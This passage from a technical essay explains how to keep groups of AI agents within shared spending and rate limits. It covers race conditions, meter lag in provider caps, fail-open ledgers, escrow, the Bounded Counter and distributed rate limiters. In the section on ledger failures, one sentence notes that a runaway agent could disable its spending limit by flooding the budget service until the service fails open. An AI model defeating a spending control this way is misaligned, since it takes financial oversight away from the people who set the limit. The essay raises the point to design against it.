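|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 69 | 3 of 3 |
| Python, lock and reservation | 60 | 0 of 30 | 23 | 1 of 3 |
| Rust, split budget | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Rust, split budget | 100 | 0 of 30 | 69 | 3 of 3 |
| Rust, shared budget with lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 of 3 |

The overshoot in the first row matches the formula's prediction of 3 × 23 − 60 = 9 units. The other rows show the work lost by preventing overshoot. With the lock, a second child could not start because two reservations of 31 exceed 60, although two calls would actually have cost only 46. After the first call settled, 37 units were free, so a child that waited and asked again could have made its call. Splitting the 60 units three ways left each child 20, less than any reservation, so no work got done. Average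 spending in the last row is not comparable with the rest because Khan used a much shorter prompt there, with calls that cost 1 unit each.

Khan also ran the racy program with limits of 50, 60, 69 and 100 units, and it went over exactly when the three calls together exceeded the limit. A developer who tested it with a limit of 100 units would have found no fault. The fourth row is therefore weak evidence of safety by itself, because the racy version would have passed at that limit too.

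The experiment establishes less about locks than the contrast between 30 and 0 suggests. The locked Python version differs from the racy one in two ways, the lock and the reservation before the call, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The reservation probably accounts for most of the difference. Khan's Python children ran under asyncio, which switches between tasks only when one of them pauses to wait, so a program that checked and reserved without a pause, then made the call, would have been safe without a lock. Putting one lock around the check and another around the later record would have left the race in place. A lock becomes necessary when several threads can reach the budget at the same moment, but a lock inside one process has no effect on agents in another.

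The 30 trials also do not measure how often races happen in real systems. Khan wrote a program with a race condition to reproduce the fault and ran the model at temperature 0, which makes its answers nearly identical from run to run. Khan therefore presents the result as a demonstration of the mechanism and does not rely on a significance test.

A correctly locked program kept the limit just as well as one checked by the Rust compiler, but the compiler refused to build three attempts to write the race: giving one budget to two children, copying it, and spending from the parent's budget after splitting it. This protects a team that forgets the lock, but only within one program. For budgets spread over several processes, Khan recommends a shared quota service. In a small live test within one program, four sub-agents in an existing Rust agent framework drew on a shared pool that reserved the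 worst-case cost of each call. They spent $0.040 under a cap of $0.05.

### Charges that arrive late

Out-of-date balances are a separate fault, and a single agent is enough to produce it. Suppose nobody reserves anything and the company relies on a meter that adds up charges as the sellers or providers report them. If the meter lags by a time d, it shows at time t what the agents had spent by time t − d. The true total reaches the limit, and the meter doesn't show this until d later. If charges arrive at a rate r, the agents spend another r × d in the meantime. Orders already under way when the stop finally comes add their own cost w, so

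overshoot ≈ r × d + w.

If the five agents each spend $4 a minute, or $20 a minute in all, and the meter runs 10 minutes behind, they spend $200 between reaching the limit and triggering the stop. If each also has a $30 order in progress, w is $150 and the total ends near $1,350. To stay within $1,000, the company would have to set the stop at $650. If the meter ran a day behind, the agents would spend $28,800 during the lag alone.

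This margin is only as accurate as the estimate of r. An agent stuck in a loop spends faster than usual, and a workflow that creates more agents raises r with each one, so the margin tends to be too small when the company needs it. A lock doesn't help, because all five agents would still read the same old figure. A ledger that reserves money avoids the delay by counting each order when it approves the order, before any charge exists.

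A check that runs after each call can't stop the call that exceeds the limit, even if the meter has no lag. Khan tested this with a single agent in a retry loop. A budget in the LiteLLM gateway, applied after each call, overshot in all 30 runs. A four-line Python counter that used estimated costs had no overshoots in 30 runs on single-agent work.

### What the providers' caps promise

The monthly caps that cloud and model providers now offer stop spending, but they rely on meters of this kind. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, a cap on a service takes effect when estimated costs at list price exceed the budget. Google Cloud uses estimates because actual costs usually take up to a day to appear, and sometimes longer. Enforcement still isn't instant, and the company gives no figure for the delay. It bills any excess as normal and suggests setting the cap slightly below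 the customer's true limit. Requests already in progress run to completion. For services without a fast estimate, the cap follows the ordinary reporting delay, so d can be a day or more.

*Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced monthly spending caps in March for individual projects using the Gemini API, through which programs call Google's models. Google's *Billing* says that billing data can lag by up to around 10 minutes and that long tasks, including agent sessions, may run past the cap. A prepaid balance can also fall below zero before the service stops, in which case Google takes the difference from the next purchase.

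OpenAI's hard limit works in much the same way. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that affected requests return an error once recorded spending reaches the limit, but that a small amount of extra usage can get through while the change spreads across the system. The recorded total can therefore end slightly above the limit.

OpenAI also offers spend alerts, which send a notification but let traffic continue. In the formula, d then also includes the time a person takes to react. If the office team reaches its limit at midnight and the owner reads the email at eight, the agents will have spent another $9,600 at $20 a minute. Setting the alert at 80% of a $1,000 budget gains the owner only 10 minutes, because the agents spend the remaining $200 in that time. If the meter lags by 10 minutes, that $200 is gone before the email goes out.

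If a Google Cloud customer lifts an enforced cap to finish an urgent job, the cap gives no further protection that month unless the customer also raises the amount. The original cap returns at the start of the next month.

### When the ledger cannot answer

A central ledger fixes the race and the delay, but every purchase now depends on reaching it. When the network or the ledger fails, the monitor has to either allow the request without checking the balance (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed).

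Products differ in how they handle a failure to read or update the budget. Lens' *Spending Controls* describes a platform that checks an agent's budget before each model request but allows the request if the budget service is temporarily unavailable, so that agents can keep working. Pydantic refuses a request if it can't read the spending counter. If it later can't record the charge, it reports an error, even though the provider has already answered and billed the call. Ignoring the error would leave the total too low and weaken every later check.

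If the system fails open, agents can spend r × T during an outage of length T. At $20 a minute, half an hour without the ledger costs up to $600, regardless of the balance left when the outage began. Failing open also means that a runaway agent could remove the limit meant to stop it by flooding the budget service with requests until it goes down. Anyone able to disconnect the service could remove the limit deliberately.

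A monitor that fails closed when it loses its connection enforces the limit but leaves the remaining money unused. The five agents can't make new purchases, even with $700 left. They can still complete orders for which they hold reservations, because the ledger has already counted those amounts, but settlement has to wait until the connection returns. It is harder to decide when to release the reservation for an order that gets no response.

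The usual argument for failing open is that an interruption can cost more than the excess spending. Willison considers the same objection to hard caps, that businesses don't want their applications to return errors when a budget runs out, but expects most of them to prefer errors to an unexpected bill of more than $10,000. That seems right for irreversible purchases that can wait a day, such as desks. It is less clear for an agent halfway through repairing a live system, where a few cents of model use may prevent a much larger loss. A company can set the rule by type of action, allowing cheap model calls during an outage but refusing all orders to sellers. The calls still need a cap, since enough of them add up to a large sum. One way to set it is to give each agent an escrow share, a small part of the shared limit that it can spend without asking anyone.

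## Dividing a limit in advance

Agents that lose contact with the ledger can keep buying safely only if the company has already decided how much each may spend.

### One dollar and two groups of agents

Suppose a network failure separates the furniture and screen agents from the other three. Engineers call this a partition, a period in which some parts of a system cannot exchange messages with others. Three premises are enough to cause trouble:

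1. No message passes between the two groups until the connection returns, and nobody can say when that will be.
2. One dollar of the limit is left, and nobody has assigned it to either group.
3. If only one group wants to spend the dollar, it must be able to do so without waiting.

If only the furniture agent's group asks for the dollar, it gets the dollar under the third premise. The same is true of the other group. If both groups ask, each receives the same messages as if it had asked alone, so each spends the dollar and the total exceeds the limit.

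Separate monitors that never communicate fail in the same way. Here the agents may have shared every record up to the failure, but neither group can tell what the other has done since.

The company can accept the overshoot. It can also give up the third premise and allow spending only by the group that can still reach the ledger, so the other group must stop. Or it can give up the second premise and assign the dollar beforehand. Zhu and Wang use a similar argument to prove that agents can keep spending in every partition only from budget that already belonged exclusively to them. Any rule that decides who gets the dollar without messages, such as "the furniture agent's group gets the last dollar", also assigns it in advance.

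### The CAP theorem and a test for rules

The CAP theorem, a better-known result about partitions, is that a system can't guarantee both consistency and availability during a partition. Gilbert and Lynch proved it for a single data object that several computers can read and write, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002). Consistency means the object behaves as if there were only one copy, so every read returns the latest value. Availability means every working computer answers every request it receives.

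The theorem alone does not settle the office case, because an agent can spend safely without knowing the latest total. If the true balance is $900 and its copy shows $700, a $50 order is fine. *Just-Right Consistency* (Shapiro, Bieniusa and colleagues, 2018) objects to treating CAP as a choice between two kinds of database, because different operations on the same data can have different needs. During a partition, a bank can accept deposits without risking an overdraft, and withdrawals are a problem only when the balance is low.

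Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, turned this intuition into a test called invariant confluence. An invariant is a rule that the data must always obey. In the test, two copies of a valid state change separately through operations that keep each copy valid, and are then merged so that the result includes the operations from both. The operations pass the test for that rule if the merged state is valid for every possible pair of copies.

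For a balance that must not fall below zero, one example is enough to fail it:

| | First copy | Second copy | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Purchases | $600 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Balance | $400 | $400 | −$200 |

Refunds pass the test because adding money to either copy cannot push the merged balance below zero. If the company instead counts up from zero to a cap, increases fail the test and decreases pass.

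Bailis and colleagues proved that passing the test is necessary and sufficient for a system to do four things together: keep the rule on every copy, answer every request, bring the copies back into agreement and never make one operation wait for another. Refusing a request because the ledger is unreachable doesn't count as answering it, since a system may refuse an operation only if that operation would break the rule on the copy at hand.

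Coordination takes time even when the network is working. From measured delays, Bailis and colleagues calculated that servers in Virginia and Oregon that must agree on every change to the same data can complete about 12 changes a second, or one every 83 milliseconds. With eight regions around the world, the figure falls to about two a second. A delay of 83 milliseconds makes little difference to an agent that spends several minutes choosing a desk, so for purchases like these, the main reason to divide a limit is network partitions. Speed matters more when thousands of agents make small paid calls against one budget.

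The paper also mentions this remedy, with an example that resembles a small version of the office. A balance of $100 is divided among five servers, and each can pay out $20 without contacting the others. Only the server itself changes the record of how much it has paid out, so two copies can't diverge on that number. If each server stays within its $20, the total can't exceed $100.

### Escrow inside one database

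The idea of setting part of a balance aside comes from O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986), which deals with transactions that last a long time. For example, a customer asks what a large order would cost, the clerk works out discounts and delivery, and the customer thinks it over. Nobody else can sell the item if the database locks the stock record during this time, but without a lock the goods may be gone when the customer says yes.

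In O'Neil's method, the transaction places only the quantity it might need in escrow, and everyone else can use the rest. The reservations in the previous section work this way. O'Neil's database also records the lowest and highest values that the balance could reach, depending on which open transactions succeed. Applied to the office, the range changes like this:

| Event | Lowest possible balance | Highest possible balance |
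|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Furniture agent puts $400 in escrow | $600 | $1,000 |
| Screen agent puts $400 in escrow | $200 | $1,000 |
| Software agent asks for $400 | refused, as the lowest would be −$200 | |
| Screen agent cancels | $600 | $1,000 |
| Furniture agent pays $370 and finishes | $630 | $630 |

The database approves a request only if the lowest value stays within the limit, so the limit holds whichever requests succeed or are cancelled. After a refusal, the highest value helps an agent decide whether to retry. When the software agent is turned down, the balance might still end as high as $1,000, so it makes sense to try again later. If the highest value were below $400, retrying would be pointless unless someone added money. Requests return at once instead of waiting, so two agents cannot block each other forever, each waiting for budget the other holds.

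O'Neil designed the method for a single database and left open how to handle copies of the same data in several places. But one of the paper's examples suggests an answer. A corporation about to do business on several continents moves the necessary funds into a special account instead of freezing its main bank account until every site reports back. If a hurricane cuts off one site, the rest of the company can keep operating with the remaining money.

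### Moving the lines safely

*The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) extended the idea to data in separate places. In its example, two air bases have 80 aircraft each and must together keep at least 100. Each base sets a minimum of 50 and may send out aircraft as long as it keeps at least that many. The minimums add up to 100, so each base can dispatch 30 aircraft without contacting the other.

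To enforce a shared spending limit B, each agent i gets its own limit Lᵢ and must keep its spending cᵢ at or below it. If L₁ + … + Lₙ ≤ B, then total spending is at most B. The protocol lets an agent lower its own limit at any time, down to what it has already spent, because this can only reduce the sum. Raising a limit is unsafe until another agent has lowered its own enough to keep the sum at or below B.

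Suppose each agent's line is at $200 and the screen agent needs $80 more.

1. The screen agent asks the kitchen agent to give up $80.
2. The kitchen agent checks that it has not already spent the money. If it agrees, it lowers its line to $120 and then sends a notice.
3. When the notice arrives, the screen agent raises its line to $280.

Between the last two steps the lines add up to $920, which is safe. If the screen agent changed its line first, they would add up to $1,080. The exchange takes two messages, or one if the kitchen agent offers the money unasked. Both agents can keep buying within their current lines during the exchange, and the kitchen agent can refuse.

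If the notice gets lost, the limit still holds, but the $80 is stranded, meaning that it is unspent but no agent can use it. A repeated notice is more dangerous. The receiver adds $80 to its line each time it processes the notice, so processing it twice would add $160. Anyone who uses the protocol therefore has to make sure that receivers discard duplicates.

The same rules apply when the company wants to change the limit. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina describe a project site that records expenses while headquarters sets the budget. Headquarters can increase the budget at any time but can't cut it below the amount it has already let the site spend. In the office, if the company has handed out all $1,000 and wants to reduce the limit to $800, it must first get $200 back from the agents. It can't do that during a partition if the money is on the other side.

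### The Bounded Counter

*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) puts these ideas into a data structure called the Bounded Counter. Every participant keeps a copy of the whole structure and exchanges it with the others when it can, and there is no central record. In the paper, a "right" is a unit of budget that a participant may spend.

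The structure has two parts. R is a table with one row and one column per agent. R[i][i] is the budget that agent i received at the start or added later, for example through refunds. R[i][j] is the total that agent i has ever transferred to agent j. The list U contains each agent's spending, with U[i] for agent i. The rights that agent i still has are

rights(i) = R[i][i] + Σ R[j][i] − Σ R[i][j] − U[i],

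where both sums run over all the other agents j. An agent's remaining budget is thus its own allocation, plus what it has received, minus what it has given away and spent. There are three main operations:

- **Spend x.** If rights(i) ≥ x, add x to U[i]. Otherwise refuse.
- **Transfer x to agent j.** If rights(i) ≥ x, add x to R[i][j]. Otherwise refuse.
- **Merge.** When another agent's copy arrives, compare it with the local copy entry by entry and keep the larger number.

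No entry ever decreases, so the larger number is always the more recent one. Each message contains the total transferred so far rather than an amount to add, so merging a repeated notice has no further effect. If a message gets lost, the next copy to arrive includes the same transfer.

The limit holds because only agent i changes row i of R and its own entry in U. It therefore always has an up-to-date record of everything it has spent or given away. It may not have heard about money that others have sent it, but then it underestimates its rights, which is safe. Adding up the true rights of all five agents cancels every transfer, since each one appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

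Σ rights(i) = Σ R[i][i] − Σ U[i] = 1,000 − total spending.

No agent's rights can fall below zero, so total spending can't exceed $1,000.

Now give each agent $200. The furniture agent buys a chair for $150, and the stationery agent buys paper for $40. The screen agent wants a monitor for $280, so the kitchen agent transfers $100 to it, and it buys the monitor. Once everyone has merged, each copy contains these numbers:

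| From ↓ To → | Furniture | Screens | Software | Stationery | Kitchen | Spent (U) | Rights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 50 |
| Screens | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 280 | 20 |
| Software | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Stationery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 100 |

The screen agent, for example, has $200 + $100 − $280 = $20 left. The agents have spent $470, and the last column adds up to the remaining $530.

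At this point the furniture and screen agents lose contact with the other three. Both groups can go on buying, and agents in the same group can still transfer money to each other:

| Event | Furniture | Screens | Software | Stationery | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition begins | $50 | $20 | $200 | $160 | $100 |
| Stationery transfers $60 to software | $50 | $20 | $260 | $100 | $100 |
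| Software buys a license for $250 | $50 | $20 | $10 | $100 | $100 |
| Furniture asks to buy a lamp for $120: refused | $50 | $20 | $10 | $100 | $100 |
| Partition ends | $50 | $20 | $10 | $100 | $100 |
| Stationery transfers $70 to furniture | $120 | $20 | $10 | $30 | $100 |
| Furniture buys the lamp | $0 | $20 | $10 | $30 | $100 |

The total is $840. When the furniture agent first asked for the lamp, $280 was unspent, but only $70 of that was in that agent's share.

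For the guarantee to hold, every payment must go through the counter, and each participant must process its operations one at a time, or two orders could use the same rights. Each participant must also preserve its entries through a crash. If the software agent restarted from a copy made before it bought the license, it would again have $250 of rights it had already used. When a participant fails for good, the others can recover its rights from their copies. But they must first make sure it has stopped and that their copies include its last purchases, since an agent that has only lost its connection may still be spending.

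The full table has n² entries, which is 25 for the office and a million for 1,000 agents. Balegas and colleagues show how each participant can use about 4n numbers instead.

### Tests across three data centers

Balegas and colleagues built the Bounded Counter on top of Riak, a distributed database, and ran it in Amazon data centers in the eastern United States, the western United States and Europe. A round trip between data centers took between 80 and 163 milliseconds. Each data center acted as one participant with its own share of the limit, which many clients drew on.

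They compared two versions of the counter with two ordinary arrangements, weak and strong consistency. Under weak consistency, a client read the local value and subtracted from it if it was positive, which is the check-then-act race from the previous section. Under strong consistency, all clients sent their changes to the eastern center, which rejected a change if another had come first.

When a counter with room for 6,000 approached its limit, only the weak version exceeded it, and the overshoot grew with the number of clients. The strong version kept the limit, but under heavy use of a single counter, conflicting changes caused half of the operations to fail with 100 clients and 90% with 200. Clients far from the eastern center also had to wait for every answer.

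The simpler version of the Bounded Counter had the same problem with conflicts inside each data center, but its throughput was about three times that of the strong version. In the other version, a server in each center ordered the operations and saved them in batches. This version had higher throughput than the weak version and added only about two milliseconds to a typical operation. The extra throughput came from batching, which the weak version could also have used. Without batching, throughput was well below the weak version's. The tests therefore show that dividing a limit can add little overhead, but not that it is faster than having no limit.

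In another test, five clients used up all 6,000 units. Most operations remained fast, with occasional delays when a center had to fetch more rights. These delays became more frequent as the remaining rights ran low. Once no rights were left, refusals were fast again because the centers stopped requesting rights from one another.

None of the reported tests includes a partition, so the claim that both sides can continue rests on the design and the correctness argument. Balegas and colleagues also checked a formal specification of the counter with software that explores possible sequences of events. The software found no violation in the cases it generated.

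### Stranded budget

The office is a harder case than a counter that many clients use up gradually, because a single order can be larger than an agent's whole share. If each agent has $200 and the screen agent tries to order a $250 screen, its monitor program refuses the order even though none of the $1,000 has been spent. If every agent tries to buy a $250 item and transfers aren't possible, none of them can buy anything. The split budget of 60 units in Khan's test failed in the same way.

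How much money gets stranded depends on the size of an order compared with the size of a share. Suppose all five agents want to buy as many items as they can at the same price:

| Price per item | Items bought from one pool of $1,000 | Items bought from five shares of $200 | Unspent with shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 33 | 30 | $100 |
| $110 | 9 | 5 | $450 |
| $150 | 6 | 5 | $250 |
| $250 | 4 | 0 | $1,000 |

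If each purchase costs p, each agent ends with less than p unspent, so n agents together leave less than np unspent. This amount is negligible for model calls that cost a few cents, but for furniture it can be the whole budget. Adding agents makes the problem worse because np grows while the limit stays the same. Securities firms face the same trade-off if they divide one limit among several exchanges. The section on trading gives a regulator's example with five exchanges.

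Equal shares also leave money unused when agents need different amounts, whatever the price. If the stationery agent needs only $40 and the furniture agent needs $350, equal shares of $200 leave the stationery agent with $160 it doesn't need.

### Three ways to divide

Equal shares are the simplest choice. The company sends each agent its amount once at the start, or writes it into the agent's settings, and no more messages are needed. This works well for agents that do similar work in many small steps, but badly for the office.

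The company could instead divide the money by expected demand. In the original example, the agents wanted to spend $350, $280, $310, $190 and $260, or $1,390 in total. Scaling these amounts down to fit $1,000 gives shares of about $252, $201, $223, $137 and $187. Every share is smaller than the order it was meant for, so again no agent can place its order. Paying for the first three orders in full would cost $940 and leave only $60 for the other two agents. When purchases are large and indivisible, the company has to decide which ones matter most. Proportional shares work better for demand made up of many small purchases.

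Forecasts also go out of date. To revise the shares, the company needs a report from each agent. It also needs a confirmation from every agent whose share is going down before it can raise the others. An agent that it can't reach keeps its old share.

The third option is to start with some division and transfer money on request. Shapiro and colleagues illustrate it with a national health budget, in which each pharmacy and hospital receives a share and contacts the others only when its share is too small. A transfer takes two messages per donor, a request and a reply, so an agent that needed the entire $1,000 would have to exchange eight messages with the other four.

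| Method | Messages for a purchase | What an agent can spend if it is cut off from everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Central ledger | Two to reserve, then settlement | Nothing beyond existing reservations |
| Equal fixed shares | None | Its share |
| Shares by expected demand | None, but each revision needs reports and confirmations | Its current share |
| Transfers on request | None if the share is large enough, otherwise two per donor | Whatever it has at that moment |

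Balegas and colleagues reduced the waiting by moving money before anyone needed it. An agent that runs low asks one with more money for half of the difference between their balances. If the furniture agent has $50 and the kitchen agent has $200, the furniture agent asks for $75, which leaves each with $125. The request also includes the total that the furniture agent has recorded receiving from the kitchen agent so far. If the kitchen agent has already transferred more than that total, it ignores the request as a repeat.

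For background requests like this one, a participant never gives away more than half of its rights. This keeps a single request from emptying its share, but it is weak protection against an agent stuck in a loop. Such an agent could take $100 of a $200 share, spend it, and then come back for $50, $25 and $12.50. The group would stay within its limit, but the malfunctioning agent would have taken $187.50 of the $200. A company that allows automatic transfers therefore needs a cap on what each agent can receive.

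For the office, the best approach is probably to combine a central ledger with individual shares. The company could leave $750 in the ledger and give each agent $50. Agents could then place small orders without sending any messages and large ones through the ledger, and an agent cut off from the ledger could still buy paper and tea. The company would base the size of the shares on how much an agent might need during an outage and how much money it can afford to leave where other agents can't use it. An agent that creates others may want to divide its share again, and a later section covers the problems this raises.

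### When some record-keepers are dishonest

All of these methods assume that whoever manages a share deducts all spending from it. This is reasonable if the company runs the monitors itself, but it fails if an attacker controls one, because a dishonest participant in a Bounded Counter can approve payments without recording them.

*Stingray* (Sridhar, Sonnino and Kokoris-Kogias, 2025) solves this problem for a blockchain, a payment system in which many independent computers, called validators, maintain the records. It is designed to let the owner of one account send many payments at once, without waiting for the validators to agree on their order. It uses 3f + 1 validators, of which up to f may be dishonest. A payment is valid if at least 2f + 1 validators sign it.

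The validators don't receive separate slices of the balance. Each one may sign payments up to the same fraction of it:

signing budget = balance × (f + 1) / (2f + 1).

With four validators, one of them possibly dishonest, the fraction is 2/3. If the balance is 9, each validator can sign payments worth 6, so the four budgets add up to 24. The owner can still spend at most 9, even with the dishonest validator's help, because every payment uses up budget at several validators. Each payment needs three signatures, at least two of them from honest validators. The three honest validators can sign for 18 in total, and each unit paid out uses at least 2 of that. The same calculation works for any f, because the honest validators have (f + 1) × balance between them and each unit paid out uses at least f + 1 of that.

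The drawback is that the owner can't always spend the full balance at once. If the dishonest validator refuses to sign anything, every payment needs all three honest validators, and their budgets run out after six payments. The owner then sends them a list of the completed payments, and they confirm that the balance is now 3 and set their new budgets to 2. After two more payments one unit is left, which the owner spends in an ordinary payment that doesn't run alongside others. As f grows, the fraction approaches one half, so roughly half of the remaining balance is available in each round, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the balance.

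In tests with computers in several parts of the world, Stingray processed 20,000 payments a second from accounts in heavy use, with a delay of half a second. Sui, the existing system it builds on, processed two a second on the same work, because payments from one account have to wait for each other. But for payments that never touched the same account, Stingray performed about as well as Sui.

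## Rate limits across many agents

A rate limit, unlike a lifetime limit, restores used budget over time, so it does not cap the total on its own. A limit of $1,000 a week, for example, permits $52,000 a year.

AI agents most often encounter rate limits set by the companies that provide their models. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic limits each organization's requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, so all of an organization's agents share the same allowance. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 coding agents that shared one access key without coordination. Three failed partway through their work, after using about 45,000 tokens each. The immediate causes were dropped connections and a server error, not refusals for exceeding a limit, but the researchers concluded that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three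 failures.

### Windows and buckets

The simplest way to enforce a rate limit is a fixed window, in which a program counts spending and resets the count at regular times, such as every Monday at midnight. The agents can spend the full limit just before a reset and again just after it. With a limit of $1,000 a week, the office could spend $1,000 late on Sunday and another $1,000 early on Monday, for a total of $2,000 within an hour. It can't spend more than that in any seven days, because a seven-day period overlaps at most two windows. A later section covers agents that split a purchase around a reset.

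An exact sliding window, like the 30-day formula earlier, never admits more than L in any period of that length, but it has to store every action in the window. A common approximation uses only two counters. In the version described by Unkey, which runs a platform for managing APIs, the estimate is

current window + previous window × fraction of the previous window still covered.

Suppose the limit is $1,000 a week, and the agents spent $800 last week and $300 in the first quarter of this week. The estimate is 300 + 800 × 0.75 = $900, which leaves room for another $100. But if the agents spent all $800 last Sunday, they have already spent $1,100 in the past seven days. The approximation prevents the double burst at the reset. It can still allow nearly twice the limit over the length of one window, if the agents spend the full limit in a burst at the end of one window and then almost as much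 again, spread steadily over the next.

A token bucket limits bursts and the average rate separately. The bucket holds at most b tokens, which are units of permission, unrelated to a language model's tokens. It gains r tokens per unit of time until it is full. An action of size x needs x tokens and removes them. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, describes a bucket that holds four tokens and gains one every three milliseconds. If a packet arrives every millisecond, the first five pass, but the sixth can't pass yet because only two-thirds of a token is left.

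The bound on a token bucket takes one step to prove. At the start of any interval of length t, the bucket contains at most b tokens, and it gains at most rt during the interval. Since every action uses up tokens,

amount admitted in the interval ≤ b + rt.

A bucket of $1,000 that refills at $1,000 a week can therefore allow $2,000 of spending in one week. To keep every week within $1,000, the bucket's size plus one week's refill must total at most $1,000, for example a bucket of $400 that refills at $600 a week. This lowers the long-run average limit to $600 a week. It also blocks any order for more than $400, however long the agents wait.

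| Method | What the program stores | Most it can admit in any period of one window |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | One count | 2L |
| Exact sliding window | Every action in the window | L |
| Two-counter approximation | Two counts | Nearly 2L |
| Token bucket | One balance and the time of its last update | b + r × window |

The choice also depends on which operations the program can run atomically. Cloudflare's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* explains that the company chose sliding windows partly because its data store could increment a counter in one step but could not run a bucket's steps as one.

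### Separate limiters multiply the rate

If each of n agents has its own bucket, together they can use up to n(b + rt) in time t. Five agents with separate $400 buckets that refill at $600 a week could spend $5,000 in a week. With separate fixed windows of $1,000, they could spend $10,000 around a Monday reset. The burst of nb happens only if all the agents use their full buckets at the same moment, which is unlikely for unrelated users of a network, but agents in one workflow often start together. Each time an agent creates another with a full bucket, the possible burst grows by b.

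*Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) starts from the same problem in network traffic. A provider with ten data centers wants to hold one customer to 100 megabits per second (Mbps). If each center enforces a limit of 100 Mbps, the customer can reach 1,000. If each enforces 10, the customer can't use the full 100 unless traffic is spread evenly across the centers. Dividing a rate leaves capacity unused, just as dividing a budget does. An agent can still spend an unused $50 tomorrow, but requests that go unused once the bucket is full are permanently lost.

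### One shared counter

The central ledger described earlier can also enforce rate limits if it tracks a bucket or window instead of a remaining balance. Kosorin, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits*, built such a ledger for workflows that share a model provider's limits. Before each call, the program checks buckets for requests and for tokens and subtracts from all of them in one atomic step. If there isn't enough left, it returns a wait time, and the workflow frees its place for other work while it waits.

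In a test against a simulated provider that allowed 60 requests a second, the share of calls that the provider rejected fell from 23.2% to 4.1%, while successful calls fell from 55.5 to 49.6 a second. The check took 1.5 milliseconds at the median and 9 at the 99th percentile. Some rejections probably remained because the provider counted requests in fixed windows while the buckets refilled continuously, so a saved-up burst could exceed one window's limit. The method also depends on complete mediation, because a script that bypasses the counter uses capacity that the buckets still show as free.

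Agyemang and colleagues put their counters in a proxy, a program that all the agents' requests pass through. In simulations with 10 to 50 agents, 72–100% of agents failed without the proxy and 0–18% failed with it. The largest gain came from the proxy's automatic retries. When the proxy only limited the number of simultaneous requests, 81.8% of agents still failed. The simulated agents gave up at their first error, so their failure rate without the proxy was higher than it would be for agents that retry by themselves.

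A single counter becomes impractical for very large or widely spread systems, though five purchasing agents are nowhere near that scale. Cloudflare's *Build a rate limiter* warns that one global limiter slows down distant requests and can handle only as much traffic as a single object can process. Uber's engineers estimated that counting every request centrally would take hundreds of Redis database clusters (Jiang, Gutal and Sheth, 2026, *Uber's Rate Limiting System*).

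### Quotas that expire

A server can avoid handling every request by giving each agent a quota for a limited time, called a lease. YouTube's open-source *Doorman* software works this way. A typical lease lasts five minutes, and the client checks in about every five seconds to report how much capacity it wants and get a new lease. If five agents share 100 catalog searches a minute, each might start with 20. When the stationery agent has little to do, the server can move some of its quota to the software agent. To stay strictly within the limit, the server has to wait to raise the software agent's quota until the stationery agent has accepted a smaller one or its old lease has expired.

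Crashes are easier to handle when shares expire than when they are permanent, as in escrow. If the kitchen agent crashes, its 20 searches a minute become available again within five minutes, and nobody has to check whether it has really stopped. If the Doorman server crashes, its replacement starts with no record of existing leases. For one full lease length, it renews the quotas that clients report they already have but grants no new ones. By the end of that period, any unreported lease has expired.

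When a lease on $200 expires, the agent may have spent all of it, so the ledger must check how much is left before giving it to another agent. A lease on searches doesn't need this check because the next minute brings new capacity, so the server can give the same rate to another agent regardless of how many searches the first one made.

The company must also decide what an agent may do if its lease runs out while the server is unreachable. Doorman lets the operator choose no limit, no access or a small fixed rate. If n agents each fall back to a fixed rate s, they stay within the overall limit L only if ns ≤ L and the server has not given the same capacity to others. *Rate Limit Quota (Work-In-Progress)* describes a similar scheme for Envoy, a widely used network proxy. That scheme can also let a client keep using its last quota after it expires, which is unsafe if the server has already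 reassigned that quota.

Doorman has no protection against clients that ignore their leases, so the company should run the client inside the monitor.

### Distributed rate limiting

Raghavan and colleagues enforced a shared limit without a central server. Each site ran its own limiter, measured its own traffic and sent updates to a few randomly chosen sites, which passed the information on. The researchers compared three ways for a limiter to use those updates.

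- **Global token bucket.** Every limiter has a bucket that refills at the full global rate. It removes tokens for its own traffic and for the traffic it estimates at other sites.
- **Global random drop.** Every limiter estimates total demand D. If D exceeds the limit L, it drops each packet with probability (D − L)/D. With demand of 15 Mbps and a limit of 10, it drops a third.
- **Flow proportional share.** Every limiter has a local bucket whose rate is a share of the global limit. The share depends on how many connections at that site could go faster if allowed. With a limit of 10 Mbps and connections split three to seven, the two sites should get 3 and 7 Mbps.

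The global token bucket was unfair in a test with three connections at one site and seven at the other, where the busier site took almost all the capacity. Random drop divided capacity fairly, but it depends on fresh estimates of demand and failed to keep the total within the limit with more than 50 limiters. Flow proportional share kept traffic near a 50 Mbps limit with as many as 490 limiters, each using about 23 kbps for updates. In another test, ten web servers shared 5 Mbps and demand moved to four of them. A fixed tenth of the limit for each server would have left those four with 2 Mbps in total, but flow proportional share delivered the full 5 Mbps, with occasional bursts above it.

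In *Distributed Rate Limiter*, a Stanford course project, Torre, Chang and Wang reimplemented these methods with two limiters and a 10 Mbps limit. Their first version of random drop peaked near 20 Mbps because demand had risen further by the time the limiters learned it was too high. After they made it drop packets earlier and more aggressively, it still averaged about 10.4 Mbps. Flow proportional share stayed close to the limit.

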